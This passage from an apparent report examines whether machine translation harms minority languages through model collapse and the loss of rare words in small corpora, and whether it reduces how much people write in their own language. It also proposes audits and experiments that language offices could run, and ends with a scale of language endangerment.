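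In both versions, the time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. A model of a large language learns from billions of sentences, and a new generation takes months or years, so this kind of narrowing would be too slow to notice. Even with 10,000 sentences, collapse would take thousands of generations. The bell curve alone therefore suggests little risk to a small language, but it describes only the overall spread, and rare words are lost much more easily.

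### Why small corpora lose rare words first

Take a word that native writers use once per million words. The chance that a random sample of a million words doesn't contain it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

A billion-word sample would contain the word about 1,000 times, and the chance that it would be missing is $e^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero.

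If a model only copies word frequencies, a word missing from one round's output never returns. Suresh and colleagues worked out how long a word lasts under these conditions. If it occurs $\lambda$ times in the original corpus, its chance of surviving $k$ rounds is at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. The more exact form of their result gives these chances of losing it:

| Occurrences in the native corpus | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
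|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

A word with 1,000 occurrences would have an even chance of lasting nearly 3,000 rounds. A word can thus be safe in a billion-word corpus while an equally common word in another language is at serious risk in a million-word one. A word that occurs once in a million words is safe in Basque, which has 3.2 billion tokens of web text, but not in a language whose corpus consists of a Bible and a small Wikipedia.

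Languages that build long words from many parts, such as Greenlandic, have especially long tails of rare words, because even an ordinary form may occur only once in a corpus. The table probably overstates their losses, because models split words into pieces and can assemble regular forms they have never seen. This does not help with irregular forms, rare roots or rare endings.

The table is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that a model picks words at random in proportion to their frequency. Translation systems usually favour the most probable word, so a rarer form such as *présidente* can disappear in a single round. A larger corpus makes it less likely that a form is lost by chance, but it doesn't prevent this kind of loss.

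### What happens if the original text stays

In the calculations so far, each generation's output replaces the previous data. Critics object that older data stays on the web after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens when new output replaces the existing data and when it is added to that data.

The mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs by fitting the best straight-line relationship. The first model fits real data. It then generates new data from its own predictions plus random noise, and the next model fits the generated data. When new data replace old, each round adds new noise of the same size, so after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times the first model's.

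When the data accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the total. Its noise moves the result by $1/i$ as much, which adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The team also considered a case between the two, in which the original data disappear but each model generates more text than the last. In this case, round $i$ adds $1/i$ to the error.

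| Training data for each model | Error after 10 rounds (first model = 1) | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output only | 10 | Grows without limit |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | about 2.9 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | At most about 1.64 |

Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories, and had each generation write as much text as the original collection. Models got worse when this text replaced the old stories, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to them. Replacing the data did damage faster when the models were set to favour probable words more strongly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original data in this experiment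 was also machine-generated.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison in *Collapse or Thrive?* to several other settings, including the bell curve. When data accumulate, the expected variance does not fall to zero but settles at a fixed share of the original:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

The figure is 98% with 100 samples per round and still 84% with only 10. The team also tried accumulating all the data but training each model on a random selection of fixed size, as a developer with a limited budget might. Error rose further than under full accumulation and then usually levelled off. Developers tend to use all the text they can find in a small language, which is closer to full accumulation.

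These results hold only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the guarantee to a broad class of statistical models, even as the share of real data approaches zero, but also constructs cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates. These artificial cases prove that keeping the old data does not always prevent collapse, but they do not show that it fails for language models.

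Archives such as Common Crawl keep old pages, so the web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Corpus builders can still cause replacement by accident if they use only recent crawls, which leave out older native text. Automated filters may also discard authentic writing because it is unusual and keep the machine text, a risk that Jarvis and colleagues raise in their position paper on low-resource communities. A language office should therefore check whether known native texts from ten years ago are still in the corpora that developers use.

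### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers use the term for any rise in error compared with training on real data alone, and others only for error that grows without limit. It can also mean that the tail of the distribution disappears, or that models begin producing output no real source would contain.

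Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen. The other counted it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. For a minority language, a lasting doubling of error would be a serious loss, whether or not it is called collapse.

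The same confusion affects a much more pessimistic line of work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues quote their claim that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. According to Jarvis and colleagues, about 1% of synthetic data can be enough, at large scale, to stop further data from bringing the usual improvement. In a theoretical model they use to illustrate this, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is clean, but a hundred times as much if a tenth of it is synthetic.

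This is compatible with what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found. They ask whether error keeps growing from one model generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data can still reduce it as far as clean data would. Error can stop growing and still remain above the level that clean data would reach. That limit matters most for languages with enough text to approach it. Where only a few thousand pages exist, the shortage of text probably holds a model back long before the limit does.

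Kazdan and colleagues found a similar division when they trained a Google model on mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Adding some synthetic examples helped when there were about 1,000 real ones or fewer, but almost always did harm when there were more real ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long total collapse would take, which is when a model produces only one item. In the simple word-copying model, the expected time is proportional to the corpus's size times its entropy, a measure of its variety. For all public text, this gives trillions of generations. Jarvis and colleagues reply that the estimate assumes a wealth of data that many languages lack. They are right about the assumption, but the same formula gives something like millions of generations even for a million-word corpus. Total collapse is therefore not a realistic danger for any language, though the loss of rare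 words within five or ten generations could be, and both groups expect some loss from the tail of the distribution.

### What a stable average can hide

Most of the reassuring results are about average error, to which rare words contribute little, so a model could lose thousands of them with barely any change in its score. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that had established whether accumulating data also protects the rare end of the distribution, where these words fall.

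An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggests that keeping real data in the training set may not preserve variety. They trained a series of models on photographs of faces and kept the real photographs in the data throughout. Error rose much more slowly than when they replaced the photographs, but variety still fell. The later models continued to produce faces of different genders but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories.

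The regression result also doesn't account for systematic errors. If each model adds ten times as much machine data as there was real data to begin with, extending the calculation gives an error of only about 1.13 after ten rounds. This is lower than before because a larger sample copies the previous model more exactly. Adding this much machine text looks harmless here only because the theory assumes that all errors are random, and errors in different directions partly cancel. If a translation system avoids the same construction every time, its errors don't cancel.

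A small calculation shows what repeated avoidance could do. Let $f_0$ be how often a form occurs in native text, and let $s$ be the machine share of the corpus, as before. Let $r$ be how often a model writes the form, divided by how often the form occurs in the model's training text. If all the machine text comes from the latest model and the share stays constant, the form's frequency in the next corpus is

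$$f_{k+1} = (1 - s)f_0 + s\,r\,f_k$$

As long as $rs$ is below 1, the frequency settles at

$$f = f_0\,\frac{1 - s}{1 - rs}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that each model uses a form half as often as its training text does, so $r = 0.5$.

| Machine share of the corpus | Frequency after one round (native text = 100%) | Frequency after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
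| 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 55% | 18% |

At a machine share of 20%, nearly all the damage occurs in the first round, and the feedback adds almost nothing. At 90%, the later rounds together do nearly as much damage as the first. They also do it quickly, with the frequency down to 26% after three rounds. Whether build-up is worth worrying about therefore depends largely on the result of the machine-text audit.

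If a form is overused ($r$ above 1) and $rs$ reaches 1, however, its frequency keeps rising instead of settling, until the form appears everywhere it could. With models that overuse a form by a quarter, this happens once machine text makes up 80% of the corpus. Unnecessary uses of the Basque pronoun *nik*, for example, could spread in this way.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow or reverse the change. Older translations stay on the web alongside the newest ones, editors correct some of the text, and a better system may have an $r$ closer to 1 than its predecessor did. The calculation also treats $r$ as fixed, although a model may behave differently once a form becomes very rare.

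### The claim that small languages collapse first

Jarvis and colleagues are right that generated text overwhelms a small body of real writing more easily than a large one. They also expect the amount of generated text to follow population, because almost anyone can produce it, while the amount of real text follows wealth and access. The machine-generated share would then rise fastest where there is the least human text. This forecast is plausible, and an audit could check it.

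Jarvis and colleagues make a weaker argument that a small language itself belongs to the tail of a multilingual model's distribution. Users normally tell a multilingual model which language to write in, so the rarity of Basque relative to English need not keep it out of the output. They acknowledge this and say it is an open question how collapse affects a small language within a larger model.

Their own demonstration does little to answer this question. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. When they added sentences that GPT-2 had generated in each language, the perplexity distributions shifted lower and began to overlap. They interpret this as the homogenising effect of collapse.

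GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, so its perplexity mostly reflects how unfamiliar a language is to an English model, not how little text exists in that language. The figures changed most for Swedish and Polish, which are national languages with large amounts of text. A model also tends to give low perplexity to its own output, so adding that output would lower the overall figures even if no later model became worse. The main text describes 16,000 sentences and 2,000 generated samples, but the figure's caption gives 15,000 and 5,000. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it is too weak to inform a decision about a particular language.

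They also consider whether copying could do some good. In laboratory experiments where people learn an invented language from one another in a chain, the language tends to become more regular and easier to learn. Vanmassenhove describes the same research and emphasises that such structure emerges when people have to communicate. Without that pressure, useful distinctions can disappear. Speakers restore a distinction when they need it to be understood, which doesn't happen on a machine-translated page that has no readers.

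### How translation differs from a model copying itself

In each round, a translation system starts from source text, most of it in larger languages, and that text keeps changing. New English articles bring new names, subjects and facts, so successive Basque translations would not drift from one subject to an unrelated one. If the system knows the Basque word for "otter", it will also keep producing it when it translates articles about otters, however rare the word is in Basque texts.

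Translating from an English source does not preserve features of Basque that English lacks. Nothing in the source prompts the use of a Basque idiom with no English counterpart, and the source includes "I" in sentences where Basque would leave out *nik*. Each new article skews the translation in the same direction, so adding new text does not cancel the error and may reinforce it. Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues in which machine translations kept closer to the source's sentence structure than human ones did. After many rounds, the Basque output would probably have up-to-date vocabulary but sentence structure increasingly like that of English.

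Source text may also become less varied. If Visokay and colleagues are right that AI text appears on about a third of English-only pages, some Basque translations are already made from AI-generated English.

Another difference is that the translations on the web come from many companies' systems. Few researchers have examined the long-term effects of models training on one another's output, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). An odd word that only one system uses will probably become rarer as the systems' output mixes. But most systems tend toward literal sentence structure and common words, and mixing their output won't remove those tendencies.

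The closest experiment on translation concerns a loop within training. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained systems by repeated back-translation in both directions, without any human translations. To imitate a low-resource language, they chose a small Llama model that handled Polish poorly and gave it only 100,000 Polish sentences.

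The loop often failed. Some systems copied the input unchanged, which training rewarded because the original was then trivial to recover. Others produced nearly the same output for every sentence, which gave the system no information about the original it was supposed to recover. The team stabilised early training by making 2% of the examples random pairs of unrelated English and Polish sentences, from which the model learned what language to write in. For English and French, with models that were already good at both languages, the loop worked from the start.

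Repeated training on machine output can therefore improve a good system but ruin a weak one. Scores also rose when several systems that had each learned a different extra language produced the translations jointly. The average gain was 1.7 chrF points for translation from English and 0.67 for translation into English, which fits the idea that independent mistakes partly cancel.

This still differs from the data loop, because the targets were always real Polish sentences and no system learned from pages that an earlier one had published. None of the other experiments described here trains translation systems on their predecessors' published output either, and none follows a minority language through several generations of models. Jarvis and colleagues also observe that most work on collapse uses theoretical models, tightly controlled data or well-resourced settings. The build-up of errors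 in small languages is still conjecture. Theory gives good reasons to expect it under some conditions, but none of these studies has measured it.

### A test for build-up

A language office could run the missing experiment on a small scale. It would need a modest translation system into the language, trained on pairs whose target side is native text, and English articles divided into four batches.

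1. The first system translates the first batch. The programmer adds the translations to the native training text and trains a second system from scratch.
2. The second system translates the second batch, the programmer adds that too, and the process continues until there are five systems.
3. In a separate control series, the first system translates all four batches. The programmer trains four more systems, adding one batch at a time in the same order.

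The fifth system in the main series will probably be worse than the first, but that could simply be because it trained on more machine text. The control series is essential for checking this, because its fifth system trained on just as much machine text, all of it from the first system. If the two fifth systems are equally good, machine text lowers quality but the errors are not building up. If the main series is clearly worse, and the gap widens from round to round, the errors are building up.

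The batches should be large enough to raise the machine share to the level the office found in its audit. The systems should choose words the way public translation services do, and the translations should go through the filters developers normally apply. Training nine systems three times each takes 27 runs.

An average score would miss the most likely damage, which is the loss of rare forms. Before starting, speakers should list perhaps 200 rare words, idioms and constructions that occur in native text. All the systems then translate the same new English passages, for which the office has good human translations, and the programmer counts how often each form appears in the human and machine versions. These counts need to be large. If a form occurs 100 times in the human translations and 50 times in the machine ones, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.70, so combining similar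 forms is better than relying on one. Speakers should also rate the naturalness of whole passages without knowing which system produced them.

A cheaper check is to translate the same thousand English sentences with each major public system once a year and save the results. If rare forms become less frequent over several versions but hold steady in new native writing, this suggests that errors are building up. It doesn't prove it, because a developer may have changed how the system chooses words. It would be easier to interpret translations that keep becoming more varied and natural, because they would show that errors are not building up faster than developers are removing them.

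Average quality has so far been improving. Meta's 2026 system translates about twice as many languages into English at a useful standard as its 2022 predecessor did, although machine translations were accumulating on the web in the meantime. This is evidence against a general downward spiral. It does not show what is happening to idiom and rare grammar in translations into small languages, because Meta's automatic measures cannot adequately assess them.

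## Finding out whether translation makes people write less in their own language

A corpus depends on writers for good new text, because filters can only keep bad text out. The fourth of the five claims is that translation software gives writers less reason to use a small language. This claim is the least tested of the five, and translation can also have the opposite effect.

Inward translation is from the dominant language (the larger one that most speakers of the small language also use) into the small one. It can replace local writing, because a Welsh speaker who can read an English article in Welsh no longer depends on Welsh authors. Outward translation is from the small language into the dominant language or any other. It can reward local writing by bringing it readers who don't know the language. Google Translate and chatbots normally offer both, so when they add a language, its writers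 experience both effects at once.

### What a writer stands to gain

Imagine a million readers who all read the dominant language, 50,000 of whom also read the small one. A post in the dominant language has 20 times the potential audience. If outward translation lets a small-language post reach a share $a$ of the other 950,000 people, its potential audience becomes

$$50{,}000 + 950{,}000\,a$$

With $a = 0.2$, the audience for writing in the minority language is 240,000, and the dominant language's advantage falls from 20 times to about 4 times. Even perfect outward translation would only make the two audiences equal.

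Posts compete for attention, and a small language has fewer of them, so people may have a reason to write in it even though potential audience alone would give them none. Suppose people publish 10,000 posts a day in the dominant language and 100 in the small one, and everyone reads ten a day, picked at random. The 50,000 people who prefer to read in the small language do so whenever they can. With outward translation, everyone else is a fifth as likely to pick a given small-language post as a given dominant-language one.

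| Translation available | Readers of a small-language post | Readers of a dominant-language post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 950 |
| Outward only | about 5,190 | about 950 |
| Inward only | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Both | about 240 | about 1,000 |

Without translation, the small-language writer has five times as many readers as the other writer, because loyal readers have little else to choose from. Inward translation gives those readers another 10,000 posts, and the writer loses 99% of the audience. Outward translation adds only about 190 readers, too few to make up for the loss.

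The result depends on why people read in the small language. If the 50,000 readers don't care which language they read, they already choose among all 10,100 posts, and inward translation changes nothing. If they want news of their own valley, a translated post about somewhere else is a poor substitute. If they were ten times as likely to pick a local post as a translated one, the writer would keep about 455 of them. Inward translation is therefore most dangerous where readers want the language itself and don't much mind who wrote the text.

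The order in which the two kinds of translation improve also matters. Current systems translate from small languages better than into them, so outward translation may become useful first, and its early effect on writers could be good. But a translate button adds readers only if outsiders come across the post.

### Publishing under a dominant language

Mélitz (2007), in *The impact of English dominance on literature and welfare*, studies a similar problem in the book trade by modeling how publishers decide which books to translate. According to the University of Rochester's *An Economic Model for the Lack of Translations into English*, a publisher of an original work pays a fixed cost $F$ for a flat payment to the author and for choosing and editing the manuscript. For a translated book, the publisher pays $C_{tr} + C^*$, the cost of translation plus the cost of choosing and editing a foreign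 book. If that sum is higher than $F$ for the publisher's worst-selling title, the publisher won't publish that title as a translation.

Publishers therefore reduce their risk by translating books that have already sold well. Success in a huge market is better evidence that a book will sell in translation than success in a small one. Selecting ten books from one language is also cheaper than selecting one from each of ten. Both factors favor the dominant language, so a disproportionate share of translated books come from it.

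In an earlier version, *English-Language Dominance, Literature and Welfare* (1999), Mélitz concludes that people who don't write in the leading language have less incentive to invest in their talent. This is close to the fourth claim, except that the cause is the scarcity of outward translation. Machine translation lowers $C_{tr}$ for every language. It may also lower $C^*$, since an editor can read a rough version of a Basque novel before paying anyone to translate it. In this model, better software could therefore give small-language authors more reason to write. It would not remove the advantage of having already sold a million copies in English, and Mélitz expected better book-distribution technology to strengthen that advantage.

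According to the University of Rochester's account, the model fits real publishing badly. Independent presses publish about ten times as many translations as the big commercial houses, and many of those books were not best-sellers at home.

Ginsburgh, Weber and Weyers (2008) give a more direct answer in *Economics of Literary Translation*. They agree that publishers translate more books from English than from other languages, but note that English also has far more native speakers, who presumably write more books. Using UNESCO records for 1979 to 2002, they counted 0.95 literary translations from English per 1,000 speakers, compared with 1.76 from Swedish and 1.33 from Danish. They then analysed 471 pairs of languages, allowing for population, the distance between the two languages, and literacy and income among the readers. English ranked fifth, behind Norwegian, Danish, Swedish and French.

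This is a good answer to the charge that English gets more than its share. It is less helpful on incentives, because Ginsburgh and colleagues assume that everybody writes in their mother tongue. A Catalan author who is equally fluent in Spanish can't tell from the number of translations per speaker which language offers the better chance. The researchers also left Catalan out of their data, which cover only the main European languages they considered official.

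According to the same records, publishers issued 5.7 literary titles translated into Danish per 1,000 speakers, compared with 0.04 per 1,000 speakers for English. Danish readers had many foreign books in their own language, and Danish authors still produced work that foreign publishers wanted. Norwegian shows the same pattern. A large supply of translations evidently need not suppress a small literature, at least when the language has its own state, schools and publishers. Minority languages often lack that support, and software can supply translated web pages far faster than human translators ever supplied books.

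### Translators and language skills

The best-known study of machine translation and employment, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States in the years after 2010, when Google released its translator as a phone app. Translator employment did worse in places where people took up Google Translate more. To check that the software was the cause, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that should affect jobs only through its effect on the use of translation, and ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

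Frey, writing for the German foundation Convoco, estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs were created between 2010 and 2023 than would have been expected. Demand in job advertisements for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese also grew more slowly where machine translation was popular, though the effect was weaker in IT and engineering.

The results make it more believable that employers pay less for people who know another language when software can translate, which is one step of the incentive argument. But all five languages are among the world's largest, and the study counts jobs rather than text. Someone who loses a job where Spanish was useful might still write as much Spanish as before.

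The effect could be stronger for a minority language, because a town that requires its clerks to know Basque gives people a reason to learn it well, and the town could drop that requirement if it relied on software. It could also be weaker, because the law often protects such posts, while US employers had no comparable obligation. Fewer translators would also mean less human translation in the corpus, a loss for languages that depend on it, but this would not directly reduce native text.

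### Sites where people write for free

Studies of question-and-answer sites come closer, because they measure writing. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT: its Russian version, a Chinese equivalent and two mathematics forums. Six months after ChatGPT came out, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the others. The average fall over the six months was 15%, because people took time to change their habits. Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts.

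This is good evidence that people write less in public when software meets the need that made them write. But the software was a chatbot that answered questions, and the users did not switch to another language. People also write encyclopedia articles and poems for different reasons than they ask for help with a program.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Topics that already had many questions lost share to rarer ones. Across 30 programming languages, the most common changed most. These figures are shares, which can rise even when the number of questions falls.

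People may write less in a small language even while chatbots handle it poorly. A bilingual Basque speaker can put almost any question to a chatbot in Spanish, and so can stop writing in Basque long before any software writes it well. A programmer with a question about an obscure programming language has no such alternative, because asking about Python won't answer it.

Studies of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia have had mixed results. Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, found that new and popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more editing and more readers than those that didn't. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared whole editions in twelve languages, including Swahili, Urdu, Amharic and Tigrinya, and found little sign that ChatGPT had affected the number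 of edits or editors by the start of 2024.

The figures for individual editions show how hard such effects are to detect. Edits fell by 22% in Urdu and rose by 24% in Arabic. They fell by 71% in Uzbek, although ChatGPT was not officially available in Uzbekistan for most of the period. In Swahili, edits fell by about 10%, which could easily be chance, while the number of editors rose by about 17%. A real effect of 10% on a small edition could go undetected among swings of this size. Edit counts also don't distinguish adding a comma from adding a machine-translated article.

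A decline that began before a translator arrived can also be mistaken for the translator's effect. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) describes an apparent 18% fall in posts to Reddit communities where people ask questions out of curiosity. The result was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$), but those communities had been losing about 18% a year, relative to similar ones, for at least five years before ChatGPT existed. A language office that compared writing in the years before and after a translator arrived could make the same mistake, especially where use of the language was already falling.

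### Which language bilingual speakers choose

Speakers of small languages often use the dominant language online even when they could use their own, a habit known as digital diglossia. *Can machine translation really help minority languages in Europe?* (Alvarez-Vidal and Koponen, 2025) discusses this habit among speakers of Karelian, an endangered relative of Finnish spoken in Finland and Russia. It also cites official statistics on young Catalan speakers, who increasingly use Spanish online. Google Translate has supported Catalan since 2008, so the timing would fit the fourth claim, but it would fit many other explanations equally well.

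In a survey of nearly 2,000 people, 73.7% used Karelian online, mostly to read. In a later survey of 161 people, 40% looked for information in Karelian every day, but only 17% spoke it daily. People who answer a survey about Karelian are probably keener on it than most, so these figures are weak evidence about speakers in general. They do suggest that some people mainly read the language, and translation into Karelian could draw those readers away from local writers.

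Neither survey asked about chatbots. To learn how people choose which language to use with a chatbot, a language office could ask respondents about their most recent conversation, which they will remember better than their usual practice. It should record the language, the task and the reason for the choice. Someone who wrote in Finnish because the chatbot's Karelian is bad might switch to Karelian when the software improves, but someone who did so out of habit, or because their phone's keyboard suggests Finnish words, probably won't.

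Even a chatbot conversation in the small language doesn't add to its corpus, because it stays private. Something similar seems to be happening among programmers. *Coding Alone?* reports that as individuals work with AI, how much they produce has become less closely linked to how much they take part in GitHub's public reviews and discussions. If Basque speakers moved their questions from a public forum to a chatbot and kept asking them in Basque, they would produce less public text while using the language as much as before.

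### The case that translation helps

Many supporters of minority languages want more machine translation for practical reasons. In Canada, federal services must be available in English and French, but provincial and municipal governments typically serve people only in the local majority's language, citing the cost of translation. In *Can Machine Translation meet the needs of official language minority communities in Canada?*, Bowker tested whether machine translation could make more services affordable and found that communities' needs differed.

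Translation can also reduce the work of writing. A journalist could draft in one variety of Karelian and use machine translation to put the draft into the others, and a hesitant speaker could check a sentence before posting it. Aranberri and Iñurrieta (2024), in *When minoritized languages encounter MT*, found that Basque speakers of all backgrounds already use machine translation. They expect this to affect how people use the language, but not necessarily for the worse.

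Alvarez-Vidal and Koponen compare the hopes and fears by imagining an excellent translator called MIGHTYMT, which handles speech and text on every device. In their Catalan scenario, it gives young people confidence to use Catalan online and helps older patients talk to doctors. But people may also get less practice in writing, and public bodies may treat it as a substitute for staff who speak Catalan. In the Karelian scenario, people who understand the language but don't speak it can practise without embarrassment. But large amounts of machine text could set the standard for a language that doesn't yet have one, and money for software could be taken from the community's own projects.

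These scenarios are a way of finding risks, not a forecast. MIGHTYMT handles dialects and explains its choices, which makes its benefits easier to imagine than those of a real system. In the two scenarios, new writers gain confidence and practised writers let the software write for them, but there is no indication of which group would be larger.

Lexiconista's *Do minority languages need machine translation?* is more sceptical. It argues that software which makes mistakes is suitable for understanding a text but not for producing one. Bilingual speakers would then have little use for translation into their own language, since they already understand the dominant one. Translation out of it would still be useful because it helps other people understand them. The argument has weakened as machine output has improved, but it remains strong for languages in which that output still needs a lot of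 correction.

Wikipedia administrators can test the hope that people who begin by translating go on to write articles of their own. Wikipedia's translation tool labels the articles it helps create, so an administrator can count how many unlabelled articles its users start over the following year. Comparing these users with other newcomers would be misleading, because people who seek out the tool may already be keener. If the tool gained machine translation for the language on a known date, it is better to compare everyone who joined in the year before with everyone who joined in the year after. Speakers of the language should check a sample of the unlabelled articles, since some may be translations pasted in from elsewhere.

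### A study of languages that joined Google Translate

None of the studies described here measures whether people write less in a small language after it gains machine translation. Google Translate offers a good opportunity to find out, because it added 24 languages in May 2022, including Guarani and Quechua, and 110 in June 2024, including Breton and Faroese. Researchers could measure how much new native text appeared in each language before and after it was added, and compare that with the amount in similar languages that had not been added.

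The calculation could take the same form as the one for Stack Overflow. Let $N_{l,t}$ be the native text that people publish in language $l$ in month $t$. Then

$$\log N_{l,t} = \alpha_l + \lambda_t + \beta A_{l,t} + \varepsilon_{l,t}$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is the usual level for that language, $\lambda_t$ captures changes that affect all the languages in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{l,t}$ is chance variation. $A_{l,t}$ is 0 until Google Translate supports the language and 1 afterwards, so $\beta$ is the effect of gaining support. If writing falls by 10% in the languages that gained support and by 5% in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of about 5%.

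Whether the answer is believable depends largely on which languages are compared. Google needs text to build a translator, so it probably chose languages whose presence on the web was already growing. Comparing them with languages it never chose would make translation's effect on writing look better than it is. The languages Google added in 2024 are a fairer comparison for those it added in 2022, because it eventually chose both groups. That comparison can run until June 2024, when the second group was added. The second group then has to be compared with languages Google Translate still did not cover. Karelian is one candidate, since Alvarez-Vidal and Koponen note that Google Translate did not cover it.

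Researchers should plot the two groups for several years before the first batch joined, to see whether they were already moving apart. They should also repeat the calculation with false joining dates, such as May 2019. If the false dates produce effects as large as the real date does, the method is detecting an earlier trend, as it did on Reddit.

ChatGPT appeared six months after the first batch, so its effect could be mistaken for the effect of translation. If chatbots handled both groups of languages equally badly, $\lambda_t$ would account for this, but they may have become usable first in the languages Google chose first. The researchers could test ChatGPT and its successors in each language and include the scores in the calculation.

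Even a well-designed comparison could detect only fairly large effects. Suppose that, apart from any effect of translation, the yearly change in writing varies between languages with a standard deviation of 20%. With 24 languages that joined and 48 that didn't, the standard error is

$$20\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{48}} = 5\%$$

An estimated fall of less than about 10% could then be due to chance. If the standard deviation is 50%, which is plausible given the swings in small Wikipedias, that threshold rises to about 25%.

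A result near zero might mean only that hardly anyone used the new translator, so the researchers should collect data on its use, as Llanos-Paredes and Frey did. It might also mean that inward translation discouraged some writers while outward translation encouraged as many others. Google normally adds both directions at the same time, so $\beta$ measures only their combined effect.

### Keeping machine text out of the count

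Once a translator supports a language, people start publishing machine-translated text in it, so a simple word count no longer measures how much people write themselves. Suppose that writers of a language produce 100,000 words a month before a translator supports it and 80,000 afterwards, while machine translation adds 40,000. The count rises by 20%, from 100,000 to 120,000, although native writing has fallen by 20%.

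Removing machine text with a detector helps, but doesn't give the right answer by itself. A detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% leaves 80,000 of the original 100,000 words. After machine translation arrives, it leaves 64,000 native words and 6,000 machine words that it missed, so the total appears to fall by 12.5%, from 80,000 to 70,000. Researchers can correct for both kinds of error and recover the true figures, but only if they know the detector's error rates in that language. The comparison languages contain much less machine translation, so the errors don't cancel out when the languages are compared.

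It is safer to measure writing whose origin is known, such as letters to newspapers that check their contributors, comments by people who were active before the translator became available, and books by established authors. Researchers can also follow people who used to post in both languages and calculate the share of each person's posts in the minority language. That share falls if people switch to the dominant language, but it need not change if everyone posts less because a social network is going out of fashion. Following established writers misses people who never start, so the study should also count how many people begin writing in the language each year.

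### A smaller experiment

A newspaper with a bilingual comment section could separate inward from outward translation, which the Google Translate study can't do. It would divide registered commenters at random into three groups:

- The first group sees all comments in their original language.
- The second sees dominant-language comments translated into the small language.
- The third sees the originals, but is told that the newspaper will show their own small-language comments in translation to anyone who needs it.

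The newspaper would compare how often each group writes in the small language. A fall in the second group would be evidence that inward translation discourages writing, and a rise in the third group would be evidence that outward translation encourages it. Offering translations only in the comment section, with no option to publish machine text, would keep most of the machine output out of the results.

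Suppose 30% of the first group's comments are in the small language. The newspaper would need about 290 people in each group, counting one comment per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% in another group. Detecting a fall to 27% would take about 3,550 people in each, more than most small-language newspapers could find. A newspaper could run the trial jointly with others, or use each person's earlier comments to reduce the variation. A trial lasting a few months would still miss slower changes, such as teenagers growing up with the translations and never starting to write in the language.

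## Estimating the effect on the survival of the language

The last of the five claims, that less writing speeds language shift, is conjecture. Nobody has measured how translation software affects the number of people who speak a language, and most small languages gained such software too recently for it to have affected a new generation of speakers. But researchers know a good deal about the other causes of language shift, and their models give some idea of how large an effect would have to be to matter.

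### How a community loses its language

A language usually disappears because parents stop speaking it to their children. They may choose the dominant language because schools teach in it, employers ask for it, or the family has moved to a city where few people speak anything else. *Language and Cognition in Gaelic-English Young Adult Bilingual Speakers* names low prestige, and the resulting belief that a language is of little use, as one of the main reasons. Governments can add to the pressure by excluding the language from schools and public services or punishing people for speaking it.

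Linguists often grade the health of a language on the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS), which has 13 levels.

| Level | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | People use the language well beyond the community, in work, mass media or government |
| 4–5 | People speak it vigorously, and writing is established (4) or developing (5) |
| 6a | All generations speak it, but few people write it |
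| 6b | Some children still learn it, but it is losing speakers |
| 7 | The youngest good speakers are of the parents' generation |
| 8a–8b | The youngest good speakers are grandparents or great-grandparents |
| 9–10 | No native speakers remain |

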